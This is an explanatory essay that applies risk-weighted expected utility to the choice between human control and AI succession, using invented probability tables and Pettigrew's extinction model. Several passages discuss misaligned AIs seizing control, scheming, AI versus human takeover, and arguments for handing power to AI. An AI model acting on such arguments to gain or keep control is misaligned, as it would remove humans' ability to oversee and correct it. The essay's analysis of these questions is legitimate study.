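# How the ranking of empty, suffering-filled and modest futures decides rank-dependent verdicts on AI succession

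## The choice between human control and AI succession, and how a rank-dependent rule weighs it

AI succession is a permanent transfer from humans to AI systems of the power to decide how the future goes. The term applies whether humans live on in comfort or die out. The alternative is human control, in which humans keep the final say over the long-run future, however much work they give to machines. Either arrangement could lead to a very good world or a terrible one, and nobody knows the odds precisely, so choosing between them means choosing between gambles.

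Expected utility, the orthodox way to compare gambles, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Under a rank-dependent rule, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank from worst to best, so someone who worries about how badly things could go can give the bad outcomes extra weight. The main example in philosophy is risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which Lara Buchak of Princeton University developed. No published model seems to apply it to AI succession, though the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has applied it to the related question of whether human survival is better than extinction.

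### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, argues at length for succession. The essay proposes that humanity give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and revise their values when they meet good arguments. Such AIs could be more virtuous than people, reason far better, and keep up with technological change too fast for human institutions.

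Much of the argument rests on how much less valuable a merely decent future would be than the best one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world arranged as a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one arranged by the right values. A world nobody steers by any moral view, which the author expects if humans stay in charge, would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, a human-run future has under 1% of the value of the best one, so a sizable chance of something near the best could justify a good deal of risk. The essay leaves much of the defense of these ratios to later pieces.

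Before any handoff, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should also be skilled in philosophy, have coherent preferences, be open to changing their values and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. An early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. As long as that process works, humans keep the final say, and succession in the strict sense has not happened.

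Others in the industry expect such a transfer without welcoming it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own. Critics now call support for the transfer "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes it as a vision in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI, and distinguishes it from the rarer view that human extinction would be acceptable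 if something better took our place.

The disagreement became a public quarrel between companies on November 25. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills contrasted this with statements by rivals, including Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favor of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, along with his view that in many cases humans will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

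Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to attribute to him a wish to surrender human free will. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his reply and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a gradual handover of society's future would be a "terrible idea". Axios stood by its story. Amodei's main complaint was that the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI carrying out a task from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) gives his examples of such tasks, driving a car and designing a cancer drug. An AI doing either task would not amount to succession, which concerns who has the final say.

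The argument was still going in early December. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that readers can still fairly infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the companies denying the plan have another one, and finds every alternative either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

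Some of the objections have little to do with how the future would turn out. Amodei wrote that society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, which reads as a limit on what anyone may do, whatever the benefits. Bentham's Bulldog replies that democratic participation may matter only for the quality of the decisions it produces, and that the interests of vast numbers of future digital minds would outweigh the loss anyway. A rule for comparing gambles can account for the value of self-government only by assigning less value to futures without it. Such a rule applies directly to the rest of the dispute, which is about how good and how bad the results could be, and how likely.

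### Four futures

Four broad kinds of future are enough to show how the ranking affects the verdict. A suffering-filled future contains an astronomical amount of suffering, which far outweighs any good in it. An empty future has no beings whose lives can go well or badly. It could be a dead planet after extinction or a civilization of machines that experience nothing. A modest future falls far short of the best because its lives are mediocre or few. A flourishing future is vast and full of very good lives, human or artificial.

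Each of the four kinds of future could follow from either option. Humans who stayed in charge might go on neglecting minds unlike their own, and Bentham's Bulldog fears that they would inflict horrific suffering on digital minds at cosmic scale. Succession could go wrong if the AIs were misaligned, with goals very different from those their makers tried to give them; the essay calls it "extremely bad" to give such systems control of the world. A world populated by AIs belongs to one of the four kinds depending on what the AIs experience, if anything.

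### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains the rule with a trip to the beach. The trip has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, where utility is a number for how good the outcome is. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Expected utility is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

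There is another way to reach the same total. Begin with the worst outcome, since the trip is certain to be worth at least 2. With probability 0.8 the weather is warm or hot, which brings at least 1 more. With probability 0.4 it is hot, which brings a further 3. So

2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

REU alters only the probabilities in this second sum. A risk function, r, turns the probability of doing at least this well into the weight that the improvement receives. In Buchak's example the weights are 0.64 in place of 0.8 and 0.16 in place of 0.4, which are the squares of the probabilities, so r(p) = p^2. The trip is now worth

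2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

Regrouping the sum by outcome accounts for the missing 0.88. Cold weather has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Warm weather has a weight of 0.48 and hot weather 0.16. If the best outcome had the 0.2 probability instead, its weight would be only 0.04. The same probability counts nine times as much for the worst outcome as for the best, which makes the rule rank-dependent.

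For any gamble whose outcomes have values v₁ (the worst) up to vₙ (the best), the general formula, which Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, also puts in terms of successive gains, is

REU = v₁ + r(G₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(G₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + … + r(Gₙ) × (vₙ − vₙ₋₁).

Each G is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one with the same number, and each difference in brackets is a step, the gap in value between an outcome and the next worse one. The function r must give 0 for probability 0 and 1 for probability 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. A convenient choice is r(p) = p^k. With k = 1, the formula reduces to expected utility. A larger k makes the function more convex and the person more risk-avoidant, meaning that worse outcomes get more weight than their probability. How large k should be in a moral choice is a separate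 question. Buchak favors marked caution when a decision mainly affects future people.

Risk-avoidance in this sense differs from valuing each extra dollar less than the one before, which concerns how good the outcomes are. A risk-avoidant person may value every extra unit of good equally and still turn down a gamble with a higher average, because they care more about the states in which things go badly. Buchak extends the formula from personal preference to ethics by letting utility stand for moral value, so that it can rank gambles over whole worlds.

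The best-known evidence that sensible people reason this way is the Allais paradox, which Mogensen presents as a lottery with 100 tickets. Gamble A pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on one. Gamble B pays $1 million on every ticket. Gamble C pays $5 million on ten tickets and gamble D pays $1 million on eleven, and their other tickets pay nothing. People typically prefer B to A and C to D. Expected utility theory cannot account for both preferences, because taking $1 million off the same 89 tickets turns A into C and B into D.

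REU can produce both preferences. Suppose that $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million a value of 2, and let r(p) = p^2. Gamble A then comes to 0.99^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.990, just below B's certain 1, while C comes to 0.020 against 0.012 for D. The single losing ticket weighs heavily in A because the gamble is otherwise excellent. Some defenders of expected utility reply that the regret of drawing that ticket is part of the outcome's value, which would make the preferences consistent with expected utility.

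### Comparing two options step by step

The formula becomes easier to read once it compares two options directly. Put all the futures that either option might bring into one order, starting from the bottom rank, the place of the worst among them. Let G_C be the chance, under human control, of reaching at least a given future, and G_S the same chance under succession. Then

REU(control) = v₁ + the sum over steps of r(G_C) × step,

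REU(succession) = v₁ + the sum over steps of r(G_S) × step.

Both begin from the same worst value, even if one option has no chance of bringing it about; that option simply has a probability of 1 of reaching the next future up. Subtracting one line from the other removes v₁ and leaves

REU(succession) − REU(control) = the sum over steps of [r(G_S) − r(G_C)] × step.

Each step up the ranking adds one term, which is positive if succession is more likely to reach that step or a higher one and negative if human control is. If succession were at least as likely as control to reach every step, no permissible risk function could favor control, because r never falls as probability rises. A person's attitude to risk can therefore change the verdict only when some terms are positive and others negative, with one option more likely to avoid the worst futures and the other more likely to reach the best.

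### The base case

The following figures have mixed signs. They are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything.

| Future | Value | Probability under human control | Probability under AI succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled | −100 | 1% | 5% |
| Empty | 0 | 10% | 25% |
| Modest | 10 | 79% | 20% |
| Flourishing | 100 | 10% | 50% |

Human control most likely leads to a modest future. Succession has an even chance of leading to a flourishing one, and a higher risk of both the empty and the suffering-filled futures. The modest future has a tenth of the value of the flourishing one, which is more favorable to human control than Bentham's Bulldog's guess of under a hundredth. The worst future is as bad as the best is good, an assumption many people would reject because they consider the worst future either worse or less bad than that.

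The expected utilities are

control: 0.01 × (−100) + 0.10 × 0 + 0.79 × 10 + 0.10 × 100 = 16.9,

succession: 0.05 × (−100) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.50 × 100 = 47.

REU uses the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as each one. Under human control, suffering has a 1% chance, so the probability of at least an empty world is 0.99. The probability of at least a modest future is 0.79 + 0.10 = 0.89, and the probability of a flourishing one is 0.10. Under succession, these probabilities are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. With k = 2, the risk function squares each probability.

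| Step | Size | G_C | G_S | r(G_C) | r(G_S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled to empty | 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9801 | 0.9025 |
| Empty to modest | 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.7921 | 0.4900 |
| Modest to flourishing | 90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |

Starting from −100 and adding the weighted steps gives

control: −100 + 0.9801 × 100 + 0.7921 × 10 + 0.0100 × 90 = −100 + 98.01 + 7.92 + 0.90 = 6.8,

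succession: −100 + 0.9025 × 100 + 0.4900 × 10 + 0.2500 × 90 = −100 + 90.25 + 4.90 + 22.50 = 17.7.

Succession still comes out ahead, but its lead shrinks from 30.1 to 10.8. The step-by-step comparison explains the drop. When r squares probabilities, r(G_S) − r(G_C) equals (G_S − G_C) × (G_S + G_C), so each step's term is its expected-utility term multiplied by the sum of the two chances.

| Step | Difference at k = 1 | Multiplier | Difference at k = 2 |
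|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled to empty | −4.0 | 1.94 | −7.8 |
| Empty to modest | −1.9 | 1.59 | −3.0 |
| Modest to flourishing | +36.0 | 0.60 | +21.6 |
| Total | +30.1 | | +10.8 |

Near the bottom of the ranking, both options have a high chance of leading to an outcome at least that good, so the multiplier is close to 2 and the extra risk of suffering counts almost double. Near the top, both chances are small, so the multiplier falls below 1.

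### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak names two ways in which a small change in probability can make a large difference. Existential insurance lowers the chance of a massively bad event, as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons might. An existential lottery ticket raises the chance of a massively good one; Buchak's example is SpaceX's program to colonize Mars. Buchak compares both with a steady program, such as handing out malaria nets, which does a small amount of good almost whatever happens. In Buchak's toy example, each program adds one unit of expected utility, so someone who maximizes expected utility is indifferent among them. A strictly risk-avoidant person ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last.

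The base case shows how strong these preferences are. With human control as the starting point and k = 2, three changes that each add 1 to expected utility add different amounts to REU. Insurance that turns the 1% chance of a suffering-filled future into a 1% chance of an empty world adds 1.99. A steady program that makes the modest future slightly better adds 0.99. A lottery ticket that moves about 1.1 percentage points of probability from the modest future to the flourishing one adds only 0.21. This person therefore values the insurance more than nine times as much as the lottery ticket.

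Extreme risk aversion can change the order. Someone who considered only the worst possible outcome would see no value in insurance that made that outcome less likely without ruling it out. They would prefer a program that slightly improved every outcome, including the worst.

Compared with human control, succession in the base case is mostly a lottery ticket. It moves 40 percentage points of probability from the modest future to a flourishing one. But it also cancels some insurance, because it raises the chance of suffering by four points and the chance of an empty world by 15. Risk-avoidance counts against succession in both respects, since it discounts the gain and gives the losses more weight. Succession still wins at k = 2 because its expected gain is so much larger that, even after the discount, it outweighs those losses. Buchak's ranking of insurance over lottery tickets is guaranteed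 only when their expected gains are equal. When they differ, risk-avoidance still favors insurance, but the verdict also depends on the size of the gains.

The base case uses exact probabilities, which nobody has for AI succession. Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, from risk-avoidance, and shows that the two have different effects on a standard model. An ambiguity-averse person who is otherwise neutral about risk marks down both insurance and lottery tickets when their effects on the odds are equally unclear, and prefers the steady program to either. Someone could therefore be wary of succession because its probabilities are so unclear, without giving bad outcomes extra weight.

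Supporters of succession need not accept that it is a gamble. Bentham's Bulldog presents handing control to AI partly as protection against moral catastrophe, arguing that humans have a long record of grave moral error and would probably ignore advice to change course. Anyone persuaded of this would consider the suffering-filled future more likely under human control than under succession. The step from suffering to an empty world would then count in favor of succession, and at k = 2 it would count nearly twice as much as in expected utility.

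## When the suffering-filled future is ranked worst

The base case ranks the suffering-filled future worst. So does the closest published model, in which moderate risk aversion is enough to make human extinction a better prospect than survival.

### Pettigrew's model

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies the model to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity, and perhaps for sentient life generally, and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that such work has the highest expected value. Pettigrew keeps their way of valuing futures and changes only the decision rule, from expected utility to REU.

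The model has four futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at a level of extraordinary pleasure.

| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Long happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |

The long happy and long miserable futures both last a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time, which makes 10^19 years of life. The mediocre future covers middling results, such as a long run of mixed lives or a shorter run of happy ones. Extinction has a small positive value because people go on living until it happens, so it differs slightly from an empty world, but the difference hardly matters on this scale.

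A donor with a large sum can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities grow or shrink in proportion.

The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected utility. A gift to it adds about a billion units, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of well-being. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation loses about a billion units. With a risk function of p^1.5, the order reverses, and the Quiet End Foundation comes first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. An exponent of 1.5 is not extreme. A birdwatcher with this risk function would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as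 much as a guarantee of seeing 35.

Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He expects many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with longtermists' values or with their consequentialism, and he is undecided about which conclusion to draw. He hopes the paper will make people think harder about risk without changing where they give. The argument also considers only a few options for donors, and someone who fears the miserable future could instead fund work that makes it less likely.

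### Why the order reverses

Pettigrew establishes the reversal by calculation. A short derivation, which is not his, explains it.

Let p be the probability of the long happy future and s the probability of the long miserable one. A gift that makes survival more likely multiplies both by 1 + e, where e is tiny. The ranking has two enormous steps, each worth about 10^19. One is from the long miserable future up to extinction, and the other is from the mediocre future up to the long happy one.

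The weight on the top step is p^k, and the gift raises it by about k × e × p^k. The weight on the bottom step is (1 − s)^k, and the gift lowers it by about k × e × s. Because the two steps are the same size, the gift does more good than harm only if

p^k > s.

The break-even exponent is therefore about

k = ln s / ln p = ln(10^−7) / ln(10^−5) = 7/5 = 1.4.

This leaves out the step from extinction to the mediocre future, which is 100 million times smaller than the other two. Including it moves the break-even exponent only to about 1.41.

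At k = 1.5, the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, even though the happy one is 100 times as likely. The happy future's probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes a weight of about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future, at the bottom of the ranking, goes from a probability of 1 in 10 million to a weight of 1.5 in 10 million.

### How robust the result is

Pettigrew first varies the values. Art, science and other achievements might make the long happy future better than its pleasure alone would, without making the miserable one correspondingly worse. At k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead as long as these goods multiply the happy future's value by no more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6, it is still ahead when the multiplier is 8. The derivation gives similar limits, about 2.9 and 9.

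Pettigrew then varies the probability of extinction, for which 1 in 100 is a cautious figure. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 6, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 1 in 50 when Pettigrew wrote. For exponents of 1.5 and above, changing either this probability or how far the gift shifts the risk of extinction never reverses the verdict against the Happy Future Fund. This is expected, because neither quantity appears in the condition p^k > s.

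Improving the quality of the future is a more serious test. Suppose each charity also spends some of the money on making good futures more likely, given that there is a future at all. The odds of the mediocre future relative to the long miserable one are multiplied by n, and those of the long happy future by 2n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes its rival almost as soon as n starts to rise. At k = 1.7 it needs an n of nearly 5, and at k = 2 even an n of 9 is not enough.

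Since the mediocre future already has nearly all the probability, this change roughly doubles the chance of the happy future and divides the chance of the miserable one by n. The doubling is enough to make the two sides equal at k = 1.5, but it has very little effect at k = 2, because the square of a 1-in-50,000 chance is close to zero. Almost everything still in survival's favor then comes from the mediocre future.

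The result also depends heavily on the initial probabilities of the two extreme futures. If the happy future stays 100 times as likely as the miserable one but its probability rises to 1%, the break-even exponent rises from 1.4 to 2. At a probability of 10%, it rises to 3. Lowering the chance of misery has an even larger effect. If the long miserable future had a chance of 1 in a billion, the mediocre future alone would justify survival at any exponent below 200. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore holds only if the happy future is very unlikely and the miserable one is unlikely, but not too unlikely.

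### Suffering under both options

In Pettigrew's model, extinction avoids the worst future, the suffering-filled one. Human control and AI succession each have some chance of ending in it, so the bottom step in comparing them depends on the difference between those chances. If the chances were equal, the step would cancel, and how terrible that future was would not affect the comparison.

In the base case, the suffering-filled future has a 1% chance under human control and a 5% chance under succession. The break-even exponent is then about 2.7, so people with a lower exponent favor succession and those with a higher one favor control. If the chance under succession were also 1%, with the other four percentage points going to the empty future, the break-even exponent would be about 4.5.

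Succession withstands more risk-avoidance than survival does in Pettigrew's model, even though survival there adds a hundred times as much probability to the best future as to the worst, and succession adds only ten times as much. This is because risk-avoidance discounts small chances most heavily, and supporters of succession do not consider the chance of a flourishing future small. At k = 2, a 50% chance of flourishing keeps half of its weight, while a 1-in-100,000 chance keeps one part in 100,000.

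The verdict is also sensitive to the value of the suffering-filled future, which is −100 in the base case. Lowering that value leaves the future's rank unchanged but lengthens the bottom step. In expected utility, the two upper steps give succession a lead of 34.1, and each unit by which the suffering-filled future falls below zero reduces that lead by 0.04, the gap between the tails. Control therefore wins once the value is below about −850. At k = 2, the upper steps give a lead of 18.6 and each unit reduces it by 0.078, so control wins once the value is below about −240.

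| Exponent k | Control wins if the suffering-filled future is worse than |
|---|---|
| 1 | −850 |
| 2 | −240 |
| 2.585 | −115 |
| 3 | −67 |

With an exponent of 2.585, a 50% chance receives a weight of one-sixth. Control then wins if the worst future is only slightly worse than the best future is good.

The first row assumes no risk aversion. Someone who thinks the suffering-filled future is nine times as bad as the flourishing one is good should prefer human control on expected utility alone. Two people who accept the same probabilities can therefore oppose succession for different reasons, one because of how they value suffering and the other because of how they treat risk. Evidence that people reject the gamble would not show which reason they had.

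### What counts as astronomical suffering

Researchers call the danger of such futures suffering risks, or s-risks. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) repeats the usual definition of s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish instead require suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far.

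Neither definition takes into account how much good the same future contains. A civilization spread over many galaxies could meet the second definition even if nearly all of its inhabitants had excellent lives. Such a future would include a realized s-risk, yet it would rank near the top on most ways of adding up value. The suffering-filled future is a narrower category, because its suffering far outweighs any good in it. Estimates of the probability of s-risks are therefore too high to use as the probability of the worst-ranked future, except on views that good lives cannot make up for terrible ones.

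DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks into three groups by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when a civilization runs painful simulations for research or forces digital minds to do its computing. Agential s-risks come from someone who intends to cause suffering, out of cruelty, for revenge or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks arise without any agent's involvement, and the suffering of wild animals on other planets would be an example.

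Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, partly because few agents have reason to want more suffering. The base case follows DiGiovanni, since it makes the empty world five to ten times as likely as the suffering-filled one.

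### Is the worst future as bad as the best is good?

Pettigrew's model, like the base case, assumes that the two ends are equal. One defense of this assumption draws on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, in which Shulman (2012) imagines computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and similar hardware designed for pain. His thesis is that the two would be equally efficient. If so, a civilization with a given supply of energy could make the world about as good as it could make it bad.

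Knutsson objects that this comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware. Machines that produce pain might be cheaper or easier to make than machines that produce pleasure, even if both ran equally well once built.

*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single hedonic dimension, which would at least allow them to be compared. But a single scale can extend further below zero than above it, so this view alone does not make the extremes equal. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* doubts that the intensities are comparable. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is already the limit of pleasure. The reply adds that even if the best pleasure and the worst suffering were equally intense, it would not follow that they mattered equally.

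Several moral views give suffering extra importance from the start. On some, as DiGiovanni explains, a net increase in suffering is acceptable only if it brings a much greater amount of good. Others give intense suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness can make up for it. No finite number in the base case could represent these views. On them, the better option would be whichever led to a smaller amount of intense suffering, regardless of the exponent or how good the alternative was.

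One argument that the best future outweighs the worst is that art and science add value to a happy world but take none away from a miserable one. Another is that the existence of intelligent beings is also good in itself, which would make even the miserable future less bad. Pettigrew rejects this second argument because he thinks that people value such beings for what they might do, such as loving one another or making art, and that this potential goes unrealized in a future of unbroken misery. If human cruelty caused the misery, that might make the future even worse.

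A flourishing future would probably be the work of people or AIs trying to make it as good as possible. Most of the incidental suffering on DiGiovanni's list would come from agents pursuing other goals, not from anyone trying to make the future as bad as possible. So even if the worst possible future is as bad as the best is good, the typical suffering-filled future could be less bad than the typical flourishing one is good. Cruel or vengeful agents are the exception, and the more of the bottom rank they account for, the weaker this argument is.

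None of these arguments yields a number for how bad the worst future is relative to how good the best is, and philosophers do not know how to measure that ratio. The more risk-avoidant a person is, the more their verdict depends on it. At k = 2, the verdict favors control only if the worst future is more than about 2.4 times as bad as the best is good, so a mild asymmetry does not change the verdict. At k = 2.585, an asymmetry of 15% is enough.

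### Which option has the larger suffering tail?

The base case gives succession the larger tail, mainly because misaligned AIs might be very powerful and indifferent to suffering. DiGiovanni describes an uncontrolled AI that runs huge numbers of painful computations because they help it plan. AIs with incompatible goals might also fight and create suffering as a tactic, even if none of them valued it for its own sake.

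AIs that are almost aligned may pose a greater risk of a suffering-filled future than AIs with arbitrary goals. An AI that wants only to make paperclips has no particular interest in minds, but one whose makers tried to teach it to care about minds and slightly failed might fill the universe with minds in a bad state. DiGiovanni cites a small real case from OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce as much of that text as possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* suggests that the danger may be greatest in a middle ground where developers can give an AI roughly human values but cannot guarantee that humans stay in control. This is awkward for Bentham's Bulldog's proposal to hand power to AIs because they care about ethics, and it makes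 the test of their values before the handoff more important.

Human control also carries dangers, including tyranny. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares an AI that seizes power with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. People who seize power are more likely than average to be narcissistic or psychopathic. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which is less likely in AIs, according to the essay. Developers can reward an AI for decent behavior far more consistently than evolution or society rewards people.

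The essay also gives reasons on the other side. If an AI has seized power, its training has already failed in at least one important way, and its values may be much stranger than any human's. A dictator with complete security and abundant wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone. On balance, the author leans toward thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. This judgment is about how bad each takeover would be if it happened, not how likely each one is, and most futures under human control involve no takeover. The author also expects some AIs to waste much of the future on goals that are worthless to humans, which would add more to the chance of an empty or modest future than to the chance of a suffering-filled one.

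The mistreatment of digital minds could matter more than tyranny, because it can happen without anyone intending harm. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that people might wrongly dismiss sentient AIs as mere tools. Billions or trillions of them could then work without rest, or be put through distressing simulations for purposes as trivial as marketing. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) compares scenarios by whether AIs are conscious and whether society believes they are, and finds the highest risk of AI suffering where they are conscious but society doesn't believe it. Pettigrew cites livestock as a precedent, since their average well-being plummeted and their numbers grew enormously over the centuries in which human well-being rose.

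This is the strongest argument for a larger tail under human control, but it also applies to AI control. Ruling AIs might employ vast numbers of lesser minds and care no more about them than people care about livestock. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects most AIs to have less empathy than humans, since nothing like parenting shaped them. It also expects them to be less sadistic and less inclined to run simulations full of conscious characters for entertainment.

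Better alignment techniques would reduce the risk from uncontrolled AIs, but as DiGiovanni notes, they would also give a malevolent ruler more reliable tools, and partial progress could make near misses more likely. Even an AI that faithfully served ordinary human values might spread sentient life without much concern for how that life fared.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to quantify the comparison, using what it calls made-up numbers in arbitrary units. Its entries add up to −210 for a typical rogue AI and about −228 for an AI inspired by human values, after a credit of 50 for ways of reducing suffering that nobody has yet imagined. The Center warns of huge error bars, and the gap of 18 means little when single entries of 100 are themselves guesses. The figures also measure the expected amount of suffering, whereas REU requires the probability that suffering will dominate the future.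 A small amount of suffering in every future and a small chance of an overwhelmingly terrible future can have the same expected total, but only the terrible future belongs in the bottom rank.

If human control were more likely than succession to lead to the suffering-filled future, risk-avoidance would no longer be a reason to prefer it. Suppose the base case gave human control a 5% chance of that future and succession a 1% chance, with the probability of the empty world adjusted to make up the difference in each case. Succession would then be preferred at k = 1 and at every higher exponent, even though it would still be far more likely to leave the world empty.

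## When the empty world is ranked worst, and when it is not

In the base case, succession has a 25% chance of leaving the world empty, compared with 10% under human control. This difference counts only slightly against succession, because an empty world has a value of 0 and a modest future is only ten units better. Many people would value an empty world far lower, and a few would rank it above every inhabited future.

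Billions of people alive today will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and prematurely. Mogensen (2023) suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference is whether anyone outlives them. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, and their views on extinction caused by AI fall into three groups.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. An AI that killed everyone would cause the worst catastrophe in history, but humanity's end would not be bad if an AI persuaded everyone by honest argument not to have children. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have happened afterwards, including happy lives and scientific discoveries. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people is better than one with them,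 although almost all oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

### Reasons for putting it last

Some people rank the empty world last because they leave worse futures out of the comparison. Discussions of existential risk often measure badness against extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, for instance, Greaves (2023) explores definitions that cover any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, while acknowledging that philosophers dispute whether extinction would be bad at all. Anyone who considers only extinction, disappointing survival and flourishing will rank extinction last, as will anyone who thinks astronomical suffering is too unlikely to include.

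Other people think that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this "final value" with the idea that survival matters because it allows more happy people to live. Final value would explain why people want humanity to last but do not want the population to be as large as possible. Relatedly, Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing anything involves wanting it to persist.

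Final value lowers the empty world's rank, but not necessarily below that of the suffering-filled future. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a "Hell on Earth" in which every human life is wretched. She argues that Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in that case, since he thinks there is reason for humanity to survive only in a flourishing state. Pettigrew answers two related arguments in the same way. One is that people want humanity to continue, and the other is that earlier generations made sacrifices on the understanding that it would. Pettigrew accepts both claims but replies that these people want, or wanted, humanity to continue in a good state, and a future of universal misery would not honor that wish.

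Perfectionism comes closer to putting emptiness at the bottom. Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art, science and politics. In Thomas Hurka's version, excellence has no negative counterpart, because people cannot develop their capacities to a negative degree. If achievements add up, no future can be worse than an empty one, and even a miserable future containing some art would be better. Mogensen finds it more plausible to average achievements than to add them. A run of mediocre late films can make a director's career less impressive as a whole, and extra centuries of mediocrity might do the same to human history. In that case, an empty future would rank above some modest ones.

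Some philosophers also doubt that humanity deserves to be preserved for its own sake. G. A. Cohen defended a bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist, but applied it only to things that are good on the whole. Mogensen doubts that humanity clearly qualifies, given its capacity for evil and its destruction of other species. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy.

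### Reasons for putting it in the middle or at the top

Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, which is zero if nobody exists. They therefore rank the empty world above a future in which misery outweighs happiness and below one in which happiness outweighs misery, as in the base case. The standard objection is that this view implies the "repugnant conclusion" that, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better because its total is higher. A modest future with enough inhabitants would then be better than a flourishing one.

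Mogensen discusses a variant that avoids this by splitting welfare into higher and lower pleasures and giving the higher ones absolute priority. It also implies that the best lives can outweigh any number of lives that are slightly bad only in the lower dimension. A future with enough higher goods would therefore rank above an empty one, no matter how many mildly unhappy creatures it contained.

On an equivalence view, an empty world is at most slightly worse than a happy future. If a painless end to humanity would lose nothing, the happy lives that would have followed add nothing. Many people also believe that miserable lives make a world worse, and philosophers call the combination of these two beliefs the procreation asymmetry. The asymmetry seems to make an empty world the best outcome, because a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable. Their misery would count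 against creating that population, while everyone else's happiness would not count in favor of it.

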